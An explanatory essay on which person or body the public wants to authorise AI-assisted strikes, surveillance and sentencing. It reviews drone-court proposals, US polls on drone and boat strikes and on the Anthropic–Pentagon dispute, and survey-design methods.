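# Who should authorise high-stakes AI decisions: what the public prefers, and whether the preference holds across uses

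## What authorising an AI decision means, and how surveys study it

Armed forces, intelligence agencies, police forces and courts use artificial intelligence to recommend whom to strike, whom to watch or how long to keep someone in prison. Usually a human has to approve the recommendation before anyone acts on it. The authoriser is the person or body whose approval is required. Political scientists and pollsters have tried to find out whom citizens want in that role, mostly by asking related questions rather than asking directly.

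One example comes from the war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026. The software company Palantir built the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which uses Anthropic's language model, Claude. The system ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike, according to a Military Times account quoted in Mother Jones. The Pentagon maintains that a human then decides. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee in May.

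If he is right, the human who decides could be the officer at the screen, a general, the president, a judge or an independent board. The pace of the war limits the choice. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wrote that another model, xAI's Grok, had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes, day and night. Stanley was making the case for xAI's data centres, so he may have given the software too much credit. A team of officers working in shifts can approve strikes this fast, though without much thought. A president or a panel of judges can't, unless they approve whole lists or categories of target in advance.

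### Four questions that surveys run together

If a survey asks, "Do you trust the military to use AI to choose targets?", people with very different views could all answer "no."

One objection to lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each attack, is that a machine should never decide to kill. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* distinguishes these weapons from remotely piloted drones and from AI-assisted weapons, where software recommends and an operator decides whether to fire. These categories can overlap in practice. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and a New York Times investigation found that human operators had directed it to the station, where software picked the object to hit. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that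 nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Two survey respondents who reject them may therefore have different weapons in mind.

The next respondent doesn't object to software that recommends targets. He wants a judge to approve each strike, and the pollster's wording suggested to him that the military would approve its own. Only his complaint is about who authorises the decision. Requiring a human to decide would address the first respondent's worry but not his, because either a sergeant or a Supreme Court justice would meet that requirement.

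A third person wants Congress to be the rule-setter, the body that decides in general what an AI system may be used for. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026), about Anthropic's refusal to lift certain limits on military use of its models, lists the candidates for this role as the executive branch, private companies, and Congress with the wider democratic process. International bodies are also candidates, though weak ones. UN talks in November 2026 ended with an agreement to keep talking until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Someone can consistently want legislators to write the rules and a commander to apply them.

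The last respondent accepts the software, the commander and the rules, but doubts that the Pentagon will run the system competently. This doubt concerns the deploying body, the organisation that uses the system, and some evidence supports it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog. The office surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's own tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. Ten projects are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage, but a better-qualified authoriser would not make up for a lack of monitoring.

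### How approval works now

In the armed forces, the authoriser is someone in the chain of command, whose seniority depends on the operation. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives an example from near the bottom of the chain. In August 2009, Ramos led a Ranger platoon through a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

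Ramos concludes that AI should inform lethal decisions in close combat but that humans should keep making them. His story supports only part of this. Every input agreed, and the trained human who gave approval did not catch the error, but requiring approval meant that a person answered for it. Citizens who want a human authoriser may want someone to check the decision, someone to answer for it, or both, and a person who is good at one may not be good at the other.

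The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* summarises the directive as requiring that such weapons be tested and that humans be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that commanders and operators who authorise the use of these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. These duties apply to whoever authorises the use of a weapon, but they do not determine who that should be.

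On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to the think tank CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth, worried that a hurried update might limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement over force. The deadline passed on 3 September. In late September the government had still not published a new version, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). The latest public version was therefore still the one from 2023.

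Practice may change before the directive does. Bloomberg reviewed a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised without announcement in April 2026, as reported in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine calls current systems "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates the action, and describes future systems in which AI initiates the action and a human monitors it. The monitor could stop a strike but would not approve it, so no one would authorise the individual strike in the sense used here. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

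In surveillance, by contrast, the authoriser often sits outside the agency. American police who want to tap a phone normally have to persuade a judge that they have probable cause. For foreign-intelligence surveillance inside the United States, the government applies to a secret court that Congress created in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, and that court usually hears only the government's side. Since 2008, the same court has also approved, once a year, the procedures analysts use to choose foreign targets abroad, but the analysts choose the targets. The court therefore authorises some surveillance directly and acts more like a rule-setter for the rest. A survey respondent who says "a court should approve it" could mean either role. Criminal sentencing is simpler, because a judge who reads a software-generated risk score already has the final say over the prison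 term.

### The drone court proposal

The drone court would extend the surveillance model to killing. The idea grew out of the US campaign of targeted killings and at first had nothing to do with AI. In a targeted killing, a state plans the death of a particular person, and the US has used drones for this since at least 2002. Vavrichek (2014), in *The Future of Drone Strikes*, distinguishes two versions of the court. In one, modelled on the FISA court, judges would authorise a strike before it happens. In the other, modelled on Israeli practice, they would review strikes afterwards, so the court would not be an authoriser.

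The case for prior approval starts with the fact that the government needs a judge's permission to listen to a suspect's phone calls but no permission from outside the executive to kill him. The people who pick the target also judge whether the evidence is good enough, and they have made mistakes. Vavrichek notes well-publicised strikes that killed innocent people, and a UN human rights chief's complaint that secrecy around the strikes created an "accountability vacuum".

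Opponents object that courts are too slow, since a target may be in view for only minutes. Supporters can answer that the target and the strike itself are approved separately, so a court could rule on a named target weeks ahead and leave the timing of the attack to a commander. This works for named individuals but not for what officials call signature strikes, in which the government attacks people because of their pattern of behaviour without knowing who they are.

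The court also faces a constitutional objection. The president commands the armed forces, and federal courts exist to settle disputes between parties, but a secret hearing would have only one party. Supporters reply that warrant hearings also have only one. Some critics of the strikes oppose the court because they think it would be too weak, since judges who hear only the government might approve nearly everything and give the programme undeserved respectability.

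Vavrichek expects prior approval to raise significant legal problems and to improve the legitimacy of the strikes in the fewest respects of the five policy options she compares. She thinks review afterwards could improve legitimacy substantially, but its indirect drawbacks for operations would have to be weighed. These are an analyst's qualitative judgements about how the public and other governments would react, and only surveys can settle whether citizens actually favour a court.

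### Polls, vignettes and conjoints

A poll asks everyone the same question. If the sample resembles the population, the result estimates how many people hold a view, for example that 60% want a judge to approve drone strikes. The weakness of polls is that the answer depends heavily on the options offered. A majority might say yes to a judge, a general and the president when asked about each separately, but the same people have to show which they prefer when asked to pick one.

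In a vignette experiment, respondents read a short scenario in which the researcher has varied one detail at random. Half might read that an AI system recommended a strike on a militant leader and a general approved it, while the other half read the same story with a judge in place of the general. Because respondents are assigned at random, the two groups are alike on average, and a difference in their support can be attributed to the change of authoriser. If 48% support the strike in the first group and 55% in the second, replacing the general with a judge raises support by seven points in that story. However, respondents may fill in details that the story leaves out. Some will assume that a judge saw stronger evidence than a general would have needed, so part of the seven-point difference will reflect that assumption.

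A conjoint experiment varies several details at once. Respondents usually see two options side by side and choose one, several times over. The standard summary is the marginal mean of a feature:

marginal mean = times respondents chose an option with the feature ÷ times they saw an option with it

Here is an invented example with six choices. Each option has an authoriser (judge, commander, or no human) and a risk to civilians (low or high).

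| Pair | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge, low risk | Commander, high risk | A |
| 2 | Judge, high risk | Commander, low risk | B |
| 3 | Judge, low risk | No human, low risk | A |
| 4 | Judge, high risk | No human, high risk | A |
| 5 | Commander, low risk | No human, high risk | A |
| 6 | Commander, high risk | No human, low risk | B |

The judge appears in four options (pairs 1 to 4), and respondents choose that option in pairs 1, 3 and 4, so the judge's marginal mean is 3/4 = 0.75. They choose the commander in two of four options, which gives 0.50, and "no human" in one of four, which gives 0.25. Respondents pick exactly one option from every pair, so 0.50 means that they chose options with a given feature as often as they rejected them. The marginal means for civilian risk are 5/6 = 0.83 for low and 1/6 = 0.17 for high, so risk affected these choices more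 than the authoriser did.

A marginal mean always depends on the alternatives that the researcher included, so the table does not show that 75% of people want a judge. Judge and commander were paired twice and each won once, with the lower-risk option winning both times. The judge leads only because it beat "no human" twice, while the commander did so once. If "no human" is removed from the study, judge and commander tie at 0.50 on the two remaining pairs. Real studies collect thousands of choices, which reduces the role of chance but does not remove the dependence on which alternatives were included.

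### Three senses of transfer

If a study finds that people prefer that judges approve AI-recommended drone strikes, the question of transfer is whether that finding also holds for other uses, such as surveillance or prison terms. This question has three versions.

1. **Level.** Is support for the arrangement about as high in the new use as in the old?
2. **Ranking.** Do people put the possible authorisers in the same order?
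3. **Causes.** Do the same considerations, such as trust in the agency or fear of error, move support in both?

In an invented example, 40% of respondents accept an AI recommendation for a strike if a judge has approved it, 30% if an agency official has, and 10% if no human has. For surveillance, the figures are 65%, 55% and 35%. The ranking transfers from strikes to surveillance, but the level of acceptance does not, since each figure is 25 points higher. A government that relied on the strike poll would be right about whether the public prefers a judge or an official to approve AI surveillance, but would badly underestimate how many people accept it.

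Even if people prefer judges for both surveillance and strikes, their reasons might differ. Perhaps they want judges to authorise surveillance because they distrust the agencies, and to authorise strikes because they expect judges to refuse the doubtful ones. An experiment could test this by telling some respondents that the agency has a clean record. If distrust explains the preference for judges in surveillance, that preference should weaken among these respondents, while their preference for judges in strikes might not change.

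People's ranking of who should authorise a decision can also change between uses while the reason behind it stays the same. If people want whoever knows most about the matter to decide, they will pick a commander over a judge for a strike, and a judge over a commander for a prison term. A researcher who compared only the rankings would wrongly conclude that nothing had carried over.

Vavrichek argues that drones provoke a visceral dislike that manned aircraft and cruise missiles do not, and that there is minimal public demand for more legitimate targeting outside counterterrorism. If so, a preference for judges in polls that used the word "drone" may be partly a reaction to drones, and may not hold even for other kinds of strike. Comparing a survey about strikes with a separate one about surveillance can't show whether the preference depends on the use, because the wording, year and respondents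 also differ. A cleaner design asks the same people about several uses, with matching wording and the same list of authorisers.

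## Polls on who should approve drone strikes and other targeted killings

American pollsters began asking about drone strikes in 2011, and usually asked only whether people supported them. A few questions from 2012 and 2013 also named someone who might authorise the strikes, and a few more followed in late 2025, when the US military was attacking boats it accused of carrying drugs. These questions can help show whom Americans want to authorise a killing, but none mentioned AI, so they can't show whether an AI recommendation would change people's minds.

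### The president, Congress and "checks and balances"

In February 2012 the polling company Rasmussen asked 1,000 likely voters to choose between two statements about drones. One said that the president, as commander in chief, has the authority to use them against terrorists in other countries. The other said that Congress should have to approve before the government deploys them. The public question sheet, Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2012), gives no percentages, but even percentages could not have shown whom voters wanted to authorise a particular strike. The first statement is about what the law is and the second is about what it should be, so a voter who thinks the president has this power but shouldn't have it could pick either. Also, approving the deployment of drones is closer to setting a rule than to authorising a particular strike.

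A year later, on 8–9 February 2013, Rasmussen asked another 1,000 likely voters a better question. It gave them three options, listed in Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2013): the president should have sole authority to use drones to kill terrorist threats overseas, his decision should be subject to "checks and balances of some kind", or it should never be allowed. Only 21% chose sole authority, according to Rasmussen Reports' *21% Think President Should Have Sole Authority To Order Drone Killings* (2013). Some members of Congress had just proposed a drone court, but Rasmussen did not offer it as an option. "Checks and balances of some kind" could mean a judge, a congressional committee or a second official in the White House. The other 79% also includes people who answered "never" or had no opinion, so it does not measure support for checks.

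Rasmussen also asked the same voters about police using drones for surveillance, but only whether they favoured or opposed it. If it had repeated the three options, with a police chief in place of the president, the poll would have been an early test of whether voters rank authorisers the same way for surveillance as for killing.

Later that month Senator Rand Paul was pressing the Obama administration to say whether it could kill an American inside the United States. Fox News polled 1,010 registered voters about this on 25–27 February (dates from the Pew Research Center). Zenko's *U.S. Public Opinion on Drone Strikes*, a list of poll wordings published by the Council on Foreign Relations, records that Fox asked whether the president, "on his own", should be able to authorise deadly force, such as a drone strike, to kill a suspected terrorist who is a US citizen on US soil. 32% said yes and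 63% said no, according to the national-security law site Lawfare.

Some of the 63% who rejected the president's sole authority wanted a check on him, and others did not want anyone to kill the suspect. When Fox asked about the same kind of strike without naming an authoriser, 45% approved and 50% disapproved. At least 13% of voters (63% minus 50%) therefore rejected the president's sole authority without having disapproved of the strike. The other 50 points could all have come from people who opposed the killing whoever ordered it. Even the 13% may not have objected only to the president's role, because the wording "deadly force, such as a drone strike" covers more than drones.

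Rasmussen found less support for the president having sole authority (21%) than Fox did (32%). This is surprising because Rasmussen asked about killing terrorists overseas, which was far more popular than the killing of Americans at home that Fox asked about. The gap is probably due to the answer options, since Fox's voters could only say yes or no to the president acting alone, while Rasmussen's could also choose to let him decide subject to a check.

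A third poll from early 2013, the Reason-Rupe survey, measured beliefs about the law. The libertarian magazine Reason (2013) reported that 57% of Americans believed it unconstitutional for the president to order the killing of American citizens suspected of being terrorists, and 31% believed it constitutional. These beliefs are a poor guide to what people want. HuffPost pointed out that in its own survey with YouGov, more Americans approved than disapproved of killing high-level terrorism suspects who were citizens, while respondents to a Fairleigh Dickinson University poll thought by 48% to 24% that such killings were illegal. Many people must also have been guessing about the law. The Obama administration's position was that the government could legally target its own citizens abroad, but the university's pollster, Peter Woolley, told New Jersey 101.5 (*Voters Oppose Drone Attacks Targeting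 Americans*) that most people, when asked whether it could, "say no, that can't be true".

### How much depends on the target

Fox named the president only in its question about killing an American on American soil, which was the least popular of the strikes it asked about. Gallup asked about similar targets three weeks later and did not name an authoriser.

| Target of the drone strike | Approve, Fox News (25–27 February 2013) | Support, Gallup (20–21 March 2013) |
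|---|---|---|
| Suspected terrorist abroad | 74% | 65% |
| US citizen abroad, suspected of terrorism | 60% | 41% |
| Suspected terrorist in the US (Fox: a foreigner) | 56% | 25% |
| US citizen in the US, suspected of terrorism | 45% | 13% |

Changing the target changed support by 29 points in the Fox poll and 52 points in Gallup's. Specifying that the president would approve the strike "on his own" changed support for the least popular case by 13 points. In that case, 63% rejected the president's sole authority, but this result can't be applied to a strike in Yemen, where the target's citizenship and location would usually both be different.

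Fox and Gallup also differ by 32 points on support for strikes against the same target, an American suspect in the United States. *In U.S., 65% Support Drone Attacks on Terrorists Abroad* (Davis and Newport, 2013) suggests that question order might be responsible. Fox first asked everyone about terrorists in foreign countries, whom most people were happy to target, and this may have made the later questions seem like small extensions. Gallup split its sample of 1,020 adults in half, so the people it asked about strikes in the United States had not just answered questions about strikes overseas. But the polls differed in other ways too. Between them, Paul held a 13-hour filibuster on the subject, and the attorney general replied that the president had no authority to use a drone at home against an American who was not engaged in combat. Gallup also asked about launching "airstrikes in the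 U.S.", which sounds more destructive than killing one suspect.

People's answers seem to depend on how sure they are that the target is guilty. *Americans approve of drone strikes on terrorists, poll finds* (PBS, 2015) reports that nearly three-quarters of respondents to an April 2015 AP-GfK poll thought it acceptable to kill an American abroad who had joined a terror organisation. Two years earlier, 41% of Gallup's respondents had approved when the citizen abroad was only suspected of being a terrorist. The polls differ in date and pollster, so certainty about guilt may not explain the whole gap, but the gap suggests one reason why people might want a judge. AP-GfK's question stated as fact that the target "has joined" the organisation, which a judge would have to examine. People who want certainty about guilt may accept any authoriser who can provide it.

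### Military strikes and CIA strikes

One pair of questions from this period differed only in who carried out the strikes. In December 2012 Fairleigh Dickinson University asked whether people approved of the US military using drones to attack people and other targets abroad "deemed a threat to the United States", then asked the same about the CIA. Talking Points Memo's *By 2-to-1, Americans Say Drone Strikes On U.S. Citizens Abroad Are Illegal* reports that 75% approved of the military's strikes and 65% of the CIA's.

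This comparison is about which organisation carries out the strikes, because the president could have authorised them in both cases. It is still relevant to the choice of authoriser, since at least a tenth of respondents accepted the strikes from one organisation and not from the other. The university did not ask why. These respondents may have thought the CIA too secretive or its operators less careful, or been more used to the idea of soldiers killing people. If secrecy was the reason, a secret drone court might not reassure them much.

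### The boat strikes

In September 2025 the United States began attacking boats in the Caribbean, and later in the Pacific, that it said were smuggling drugs. The attacks have continued, and one on 30 November 2026 killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*). Traditionally the Coast Guard stopped such boats and prosecutors took the crews to court. The White House argues that America is at war with the cartels and that courts don't need to be involved in armed conflicts (Reuters, 2025, *Just 29% of Americans support US military killing drug suspects*).

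The headline figure in that report comes from a poll that Ipsos (2025) ran for Reuters on 7–12 November, with a random-sample panel of 1,200 adults. Ipsos asked whether people supported authorising the military to kill suspected drug traffickers outside the United States "without judicial process". This is vaguer than Reuters's description of the question, which was "without a judge or court being involved". Overall, 29% supported such killings, 51% opposed them, and most of the rest were not sure. Support was 58% among Republicans and 8% among Democrats.

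"Judicial process" could mean that a judge approves the strike beforehand, as in a drone court, or that the suspects are arrested and tried. Many respondents probably had a trial in mind, because a boat at sea can be stopped and its crew arrested, which was rarely an option with a militant in Yemen. A trial judge has no part in authorising strikes, so respondents who wanted a trial may have no view on who should approve a strike.

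The rest of the questionnaire raises another doubt. Ipsos put a series of policies to the same people:

| Policy | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Designate cartels as terrorist organisations and permit military action against them anywhere | 46% | 34% |
| Send US military personnel to Mexico to combat cartels | 40% | 42% |
| Use force in Venezuela without its government's permission | 35% | 44% |
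| Use drones, airstrikes or missiles in Mexico without its government's permission | 31% | 50% |
| Kill suspected traffickers abroad without judicial process | 29% | 51% |
| Strike cartels in other countries even if Americans could die | 26% | 52% |

The two policies with no stated drawback have the most support. The policy described as lacking judicial process got almost the same results as the one described as lacking Mexico's permission. People probably take a phrase like "without permission" or "without judicial process" to mean that the government is skipping a safeguard, and react to that without having a firm view on who should provide it, though Americans may simply care about both equally. The policies also differ in other respects, such as whether the question contains the word "kill", so we can't tell from the table how much of the opposition is about courts.

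James Joyner made a related complaint in Outside the Beltway's *Americans Ambivalent on Extrajudicial Killing*. He considers the killings illegal and immoral, and was alarmed that only 51% of respondents opposed them even when the question was worded so starkly. He guessed that far fewer would have objected if asked about stopping drug trafficking "by any means necessary".

Reuters and Ipsos polled again in early December, with a larger online sample of 4,434 adults. Reuters (2025) reports that 48% opposed conducting the strikes "without first getting authorization from a judge or court", 34% supported doing so and 18% were undecided. Of these polls, this one comes closest to asking whether a court should authorise strikes. However, the quoted wording comes from a news report and may not match the question, since in November Reuters had paraphrased "judicial process" as "a judge or court".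 The rise in support from 29% to 34% is not evidence of a trend, because the first poll asked about a general policy and the second about a campaign already under way.

Mentioning the lack of a judge may have lowered support in the December poll, since polls that didn't mention one often found more. YouGov's *U.S. Military Boat Strikes* (2025), a survey of 1,086 adult citizens in late October, found 42% in favour of the strikes and 43% against. In a CBS/YouGov poll covered by The Independent, 53% approved. A survey reported by the military news site Task & Purpose found 62% approval for using military force against possible traffickers in the region. If mentioning a judge explained the whole gap between these figures and December's 34%, its effect would be anywhere from 8 to 28 points. That range is so wide that differences in wording, timing and sampling plainly account for much of it. The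 December poll also came after news that the military had struck one boat twice, killing survivors of the first attack.

Other unfavourable details can lower support. A YouGov poll of 1,016 registered voters in mid-December, published in the ACLU's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2026), described lethal strikes on "civilian boats" and added that the government had shown the public no evidence. Only 37% approved, although the question did not mention a judge. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, then told respondents that convicted smugglers would face prison and not the death penalty, and asked whether the Coast Guard should arrest suspects for trial or the military should fire missiles at them. Arrest was chosen by 67%, but the pollsters had steered people towards that answer and offered no "don't know", and even without the steering the choice would have been between a trial and a killing.

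Polls that do not say who authorised a strike have their own problem, because respondents make assumptions about who did. In YouGov's October survey, a quarter of respondents thought it definitely or probably true that Congress had authorised the boat strikes, 46% thought it untrue and 29% were not sure. Some of the people who approved of the strikes therefore thought that a body outside the executive had authorised them.

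### Congress, and the president's party

Pollsters have been asking for much longer whether presidents need Congress's permission to use force. *Public Opinion on Congressional Approval for Military Force* (Goldberg, 2026) combines 47 survey results going back to 1980 into a single index. Support for requiring approval has stayed above 50% throughout, and averaged 70% in 2026. The questions are about Congress authorising a military operation or a war, so the 70% doesn't show support for having a congressional committee approve each strike.

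The answers depend heavily on who is president. On average, 88% of Democrats want congressional approval under a Republican president and 60% under a Democrat. Among Republicans, 79% want it under a Democrat and 56% under a Republican. Similarly, in the 2013 Fox poll, when Obama was in office, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats said the president should not be able to order the killing on his own. In December 2025, with Trump in office, 80% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans opposed the boat strikes without a court's authorisation. Many people seem to care more about checking a particular president than about which institution decides.

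The preference can also fade once the president has acted. Goldberg pooled surveys from before and after the attacks on Venezuela and Iran in early 2026. Beforehand, 59% of Republicans said Trump should get Congress's approval, but afterwards 26% said he should have. Democrats stayed at about 95%. It is harder for Republicans to fault their own president for something already done than to agree with a rule in advance, so some of the drop may reflect loyalty rather than a change of mind about Congress. No comparable surveys exist to show whether Democrats would do the same for a Democratic president.

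### Whether asking the question weakens the norm

Nylen and Carpenter (2019), in *Questions of life and death*, object to polls of this kind on different grounds. They hypothesise that answering a poll question can weaken a citizen's grasp of the human rights norm that the pollster is trying to measure. Suppose someone has always assumed that governments may not kill criminal suspects without trial. A pollster asks whether she approves of drone strikes on suspected terrorists, and offers a scale from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove". The format implies that the killing is an ordinary policy with costs and benefits, on which reasonable people differ, so she starts to weigh up something she had regarded as forbidden. Newspapers then report the results under headlines about how much Americans like drones. Nylen and Carpenter cite research suggesting that such reports influence later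 respondents, because people's answers depend partly on what they think others believe.

To examine this, they compiled a dataset of survey questions asked after the attacks of 11 September 2001 about targeted killing and "enhanced interrogation". One of their categories, "Priming for Violation", covers questions that ask people, without explaining the law, whether a practice contrary to basic human rights law is appropriate or effective, or when they would approve of it. Killing criminal suspects without trial is one of their examples. They exclude questions about killing that explicitly state that an armed conflict is under way. The Ipsos question of November 2025 would fit this category.

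A collection of poll questions can show how pollsters phrase things, but not that respondents' beliefs changed. Showing that would take an experiment in which only some people answered a drone question before everyone answered the same questions about the norm. The gap between Fox and Gallup is at least consistent with such a change, since voters who had already considered killing foreigners abroad were much more willing to accept killing Americans at home. But the Ipsos result points the other way, since the phrase "without judicial process" reminded people of the safeguard and few supported the policy.

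Pollsters would also find it hard to explain the law before asking their questions, because the two sides disagree about which law applies. Human rights law generally forbids killing a suspect who poses no imminent threat. The law of war permits attacks on enemy fighters without trial, and the US government says it is fighting a war. Nylen and Carpenter criticise even an experiment by the political scientist Sarah Kreps that mentioned legal authorisation and harm to civilians, arguing that its questions assumed an armed conflict. If pollsters explained the law in a way that satisfied Nylen and Carpenter, the White House would consider the explanation biased.

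### The choice that no poll offered

None of these polls asked people to choose between a court, the president and a military commander to authorise the same strike. The polls raise the possibility of the president acting alone or needing permission from Congress. A court is mentioned only in 2025, and only as being absent. Zenko's list of question wordings from 2011 to 2013 contains none that names a court. No question offered a military commander as the authoriser, although commanders approve many strikes in practice.

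The polls suggest that few Americans want the president to have unchecked authority over such killings, at least when he belongs to the other party, but they can't show which check people would choose. To find out, a pollster would have to describe one strike, including the target's citizenship, location and likely guilt, and then list the possible authorisers. The list would also need an option for people who think nobody should be able to authorise the strike. Without it, their opposition to the killing would again look like support for a judge. Nylen and Carpenter's objection is another reason to include this option, since a list of only authorisers implies that the killing is acceptable if the right person approves it. Of these questions about who should authorise strikes, only Rasmussen's, from February 2013, offered such an option ("never").

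## Polls on who should decide how AI is used in war and surveillance

Hardly any polls about military AI cover which body should approve a particular strike or search, a different gap from the one in the polls about drones. Most cover whether a human must decide, or whether a technology company may limit how the government uses the company's software.

In August 2018, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked 2,000 adult internet users who should decide how AI systems are "designed and deployed" (West, 2018). Of these, 19% chose the general public, 11% company leaders, 9% legislators, 7% software coders and 4% judges. The other half did not know or did not answer, compared with 17% to 32% on the survey's other questions. People therefore found this question unusually hard, perhaps because it covered every kind of AI at once. Someone could sensibly want coders to decide how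 a chatbot works and legislators to decide whether the police may use face recognition.

The 4% figure for judges is weak evidence of what the public thinks about drone courts or warrants. The question was about setting rules for AI in general, which judges don't normally do, rather than approving a single decision. The answer options also left out the president, the armed forces and any independent board.

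When West asked separately about war, 30% thought AI should be developed for warfare, but 45% thought so if adversaries were already doing it. Gallup found a similar pattern in a 2025 poll, where 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but support rose if another country was thought to be building them (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025). Neither question covered who should judge whether an adversary really is building such weapons, and a government that wants public support has a reason to claim that one is.

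### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). In late February 2026 Hegseth gave the company a deadline to back down or lose a $200 million contract. It refused, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk, which lets the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products. He relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation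 by two votes to one. The California court's order still blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

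### Should the company or the military set the limits?

The dispute gave pollsters a concrete question about who should set the rules. On 25 February, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, and 29% said companies should have to give the military full access.

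In early March, YouGov (2026) gave Americans a similar choice in a poll for The Economist. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a survey of 1,541 registered voters on 8–12 March, added the option of a compromise between the company and the military. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) paid Morning Consult for another poll on 6–8 March. Morning Consult asked what the government should do about a company that forbids the use of its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *National Tracking Poll*, 2026).

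| Poll | Company may set limits | Government or military prevails | Middle option |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | 53% | 29% | No figure published |
| YouGov, 6–9 March | 44% | 25% | No figure published |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 42% | 17% | 23% (compromise) |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 6–8 March | Not offered | 12% (require access), 16% (ban the company) | 41% (negotiate limits) |

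Among people who picked either the company or the military, 65% chose the company in ITIF's poll, 64% in YouGov's and 71% in Change Research's. The similar results make it unlikely that any one sponsor produced the company's lead. But the options offered matter a lot. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's poll, respondents could not choose to let the company refuse. The most popular answer was to negotiate, and 31% were not sure.

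In the ITIF poll, 53% said that companies should be allowed to restrict the military, but only 14% named AI companies as the body they trust on AI decisions, so these results don't show that Americans want technology companies to make the rules for war. Respondents may simply have liked the restrictions, since ITIF's question gave bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples, and both are popular. A better test would use a restriction that most people dislike, such as a company refusing to let the army use its software to find hostages. Respondents who still defended the company would be expressing a view about who should decide.

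The uses named in the question also matter. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a poll of 1,251 likely voters by Data for Progress. In the poll, 53% thought the government should not be able to compel companies to give it unrestricted access to AI for military operations, and 66% thought so when the purpose was analysing American citizens' personal data. The same people answered both questions, so the 13-point gap isn't due to different samples. The absolute levels are less reliable, because Demand Progress campaigns against the policies it was asking about. The words "compel" and "unrestricted" also make the government's position sound extreme, and some people who would accept access with conditions had to side with the companies.

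None of the published results includes Congress as a fixed option. Change Research let respondents answer "something else", and many of those who did asked for congressional oversight. One wanted Congress to regulate when and how the government can use AI companies' technology. A poll that offers only a choice between a company and the military will probably count someone with this view as supporting one of them or as undecided.

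CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, reports that Americans thought companies and the government should manage AI together, and tended to doubt that companies would do so responsibly by themselves. This fits the view that in March many people were defending the limits rather than the company's right to set them. But the September question was about AI in general, not its military use, and people may want different bodies to set the rules for chatbots and for weapons.

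### Human approval

Americans agree far more about human control than about who should set the rules. In the ITIF poll, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's poll, 73% supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can take a life, and 12% opposed this.

Agreement may be this high because the requirement rules out so little. Any operator would satisfy it, so even a respondent who thinks that only a general or a judge should approve a killing would probably answer "support". The Pentagon would probably support it too, since it maintains that humans already make these decisions.

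Some of the support for human approval also appears inconsistent. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the same 2,200 people whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to take a human life in war, and 29% agreed. Only 12% had opposed requiring human approval and at most 15% were unsure, so at least 2% supported the requirement but also agreed that weapons could sometimes decide alone. The true figure could be much higher.

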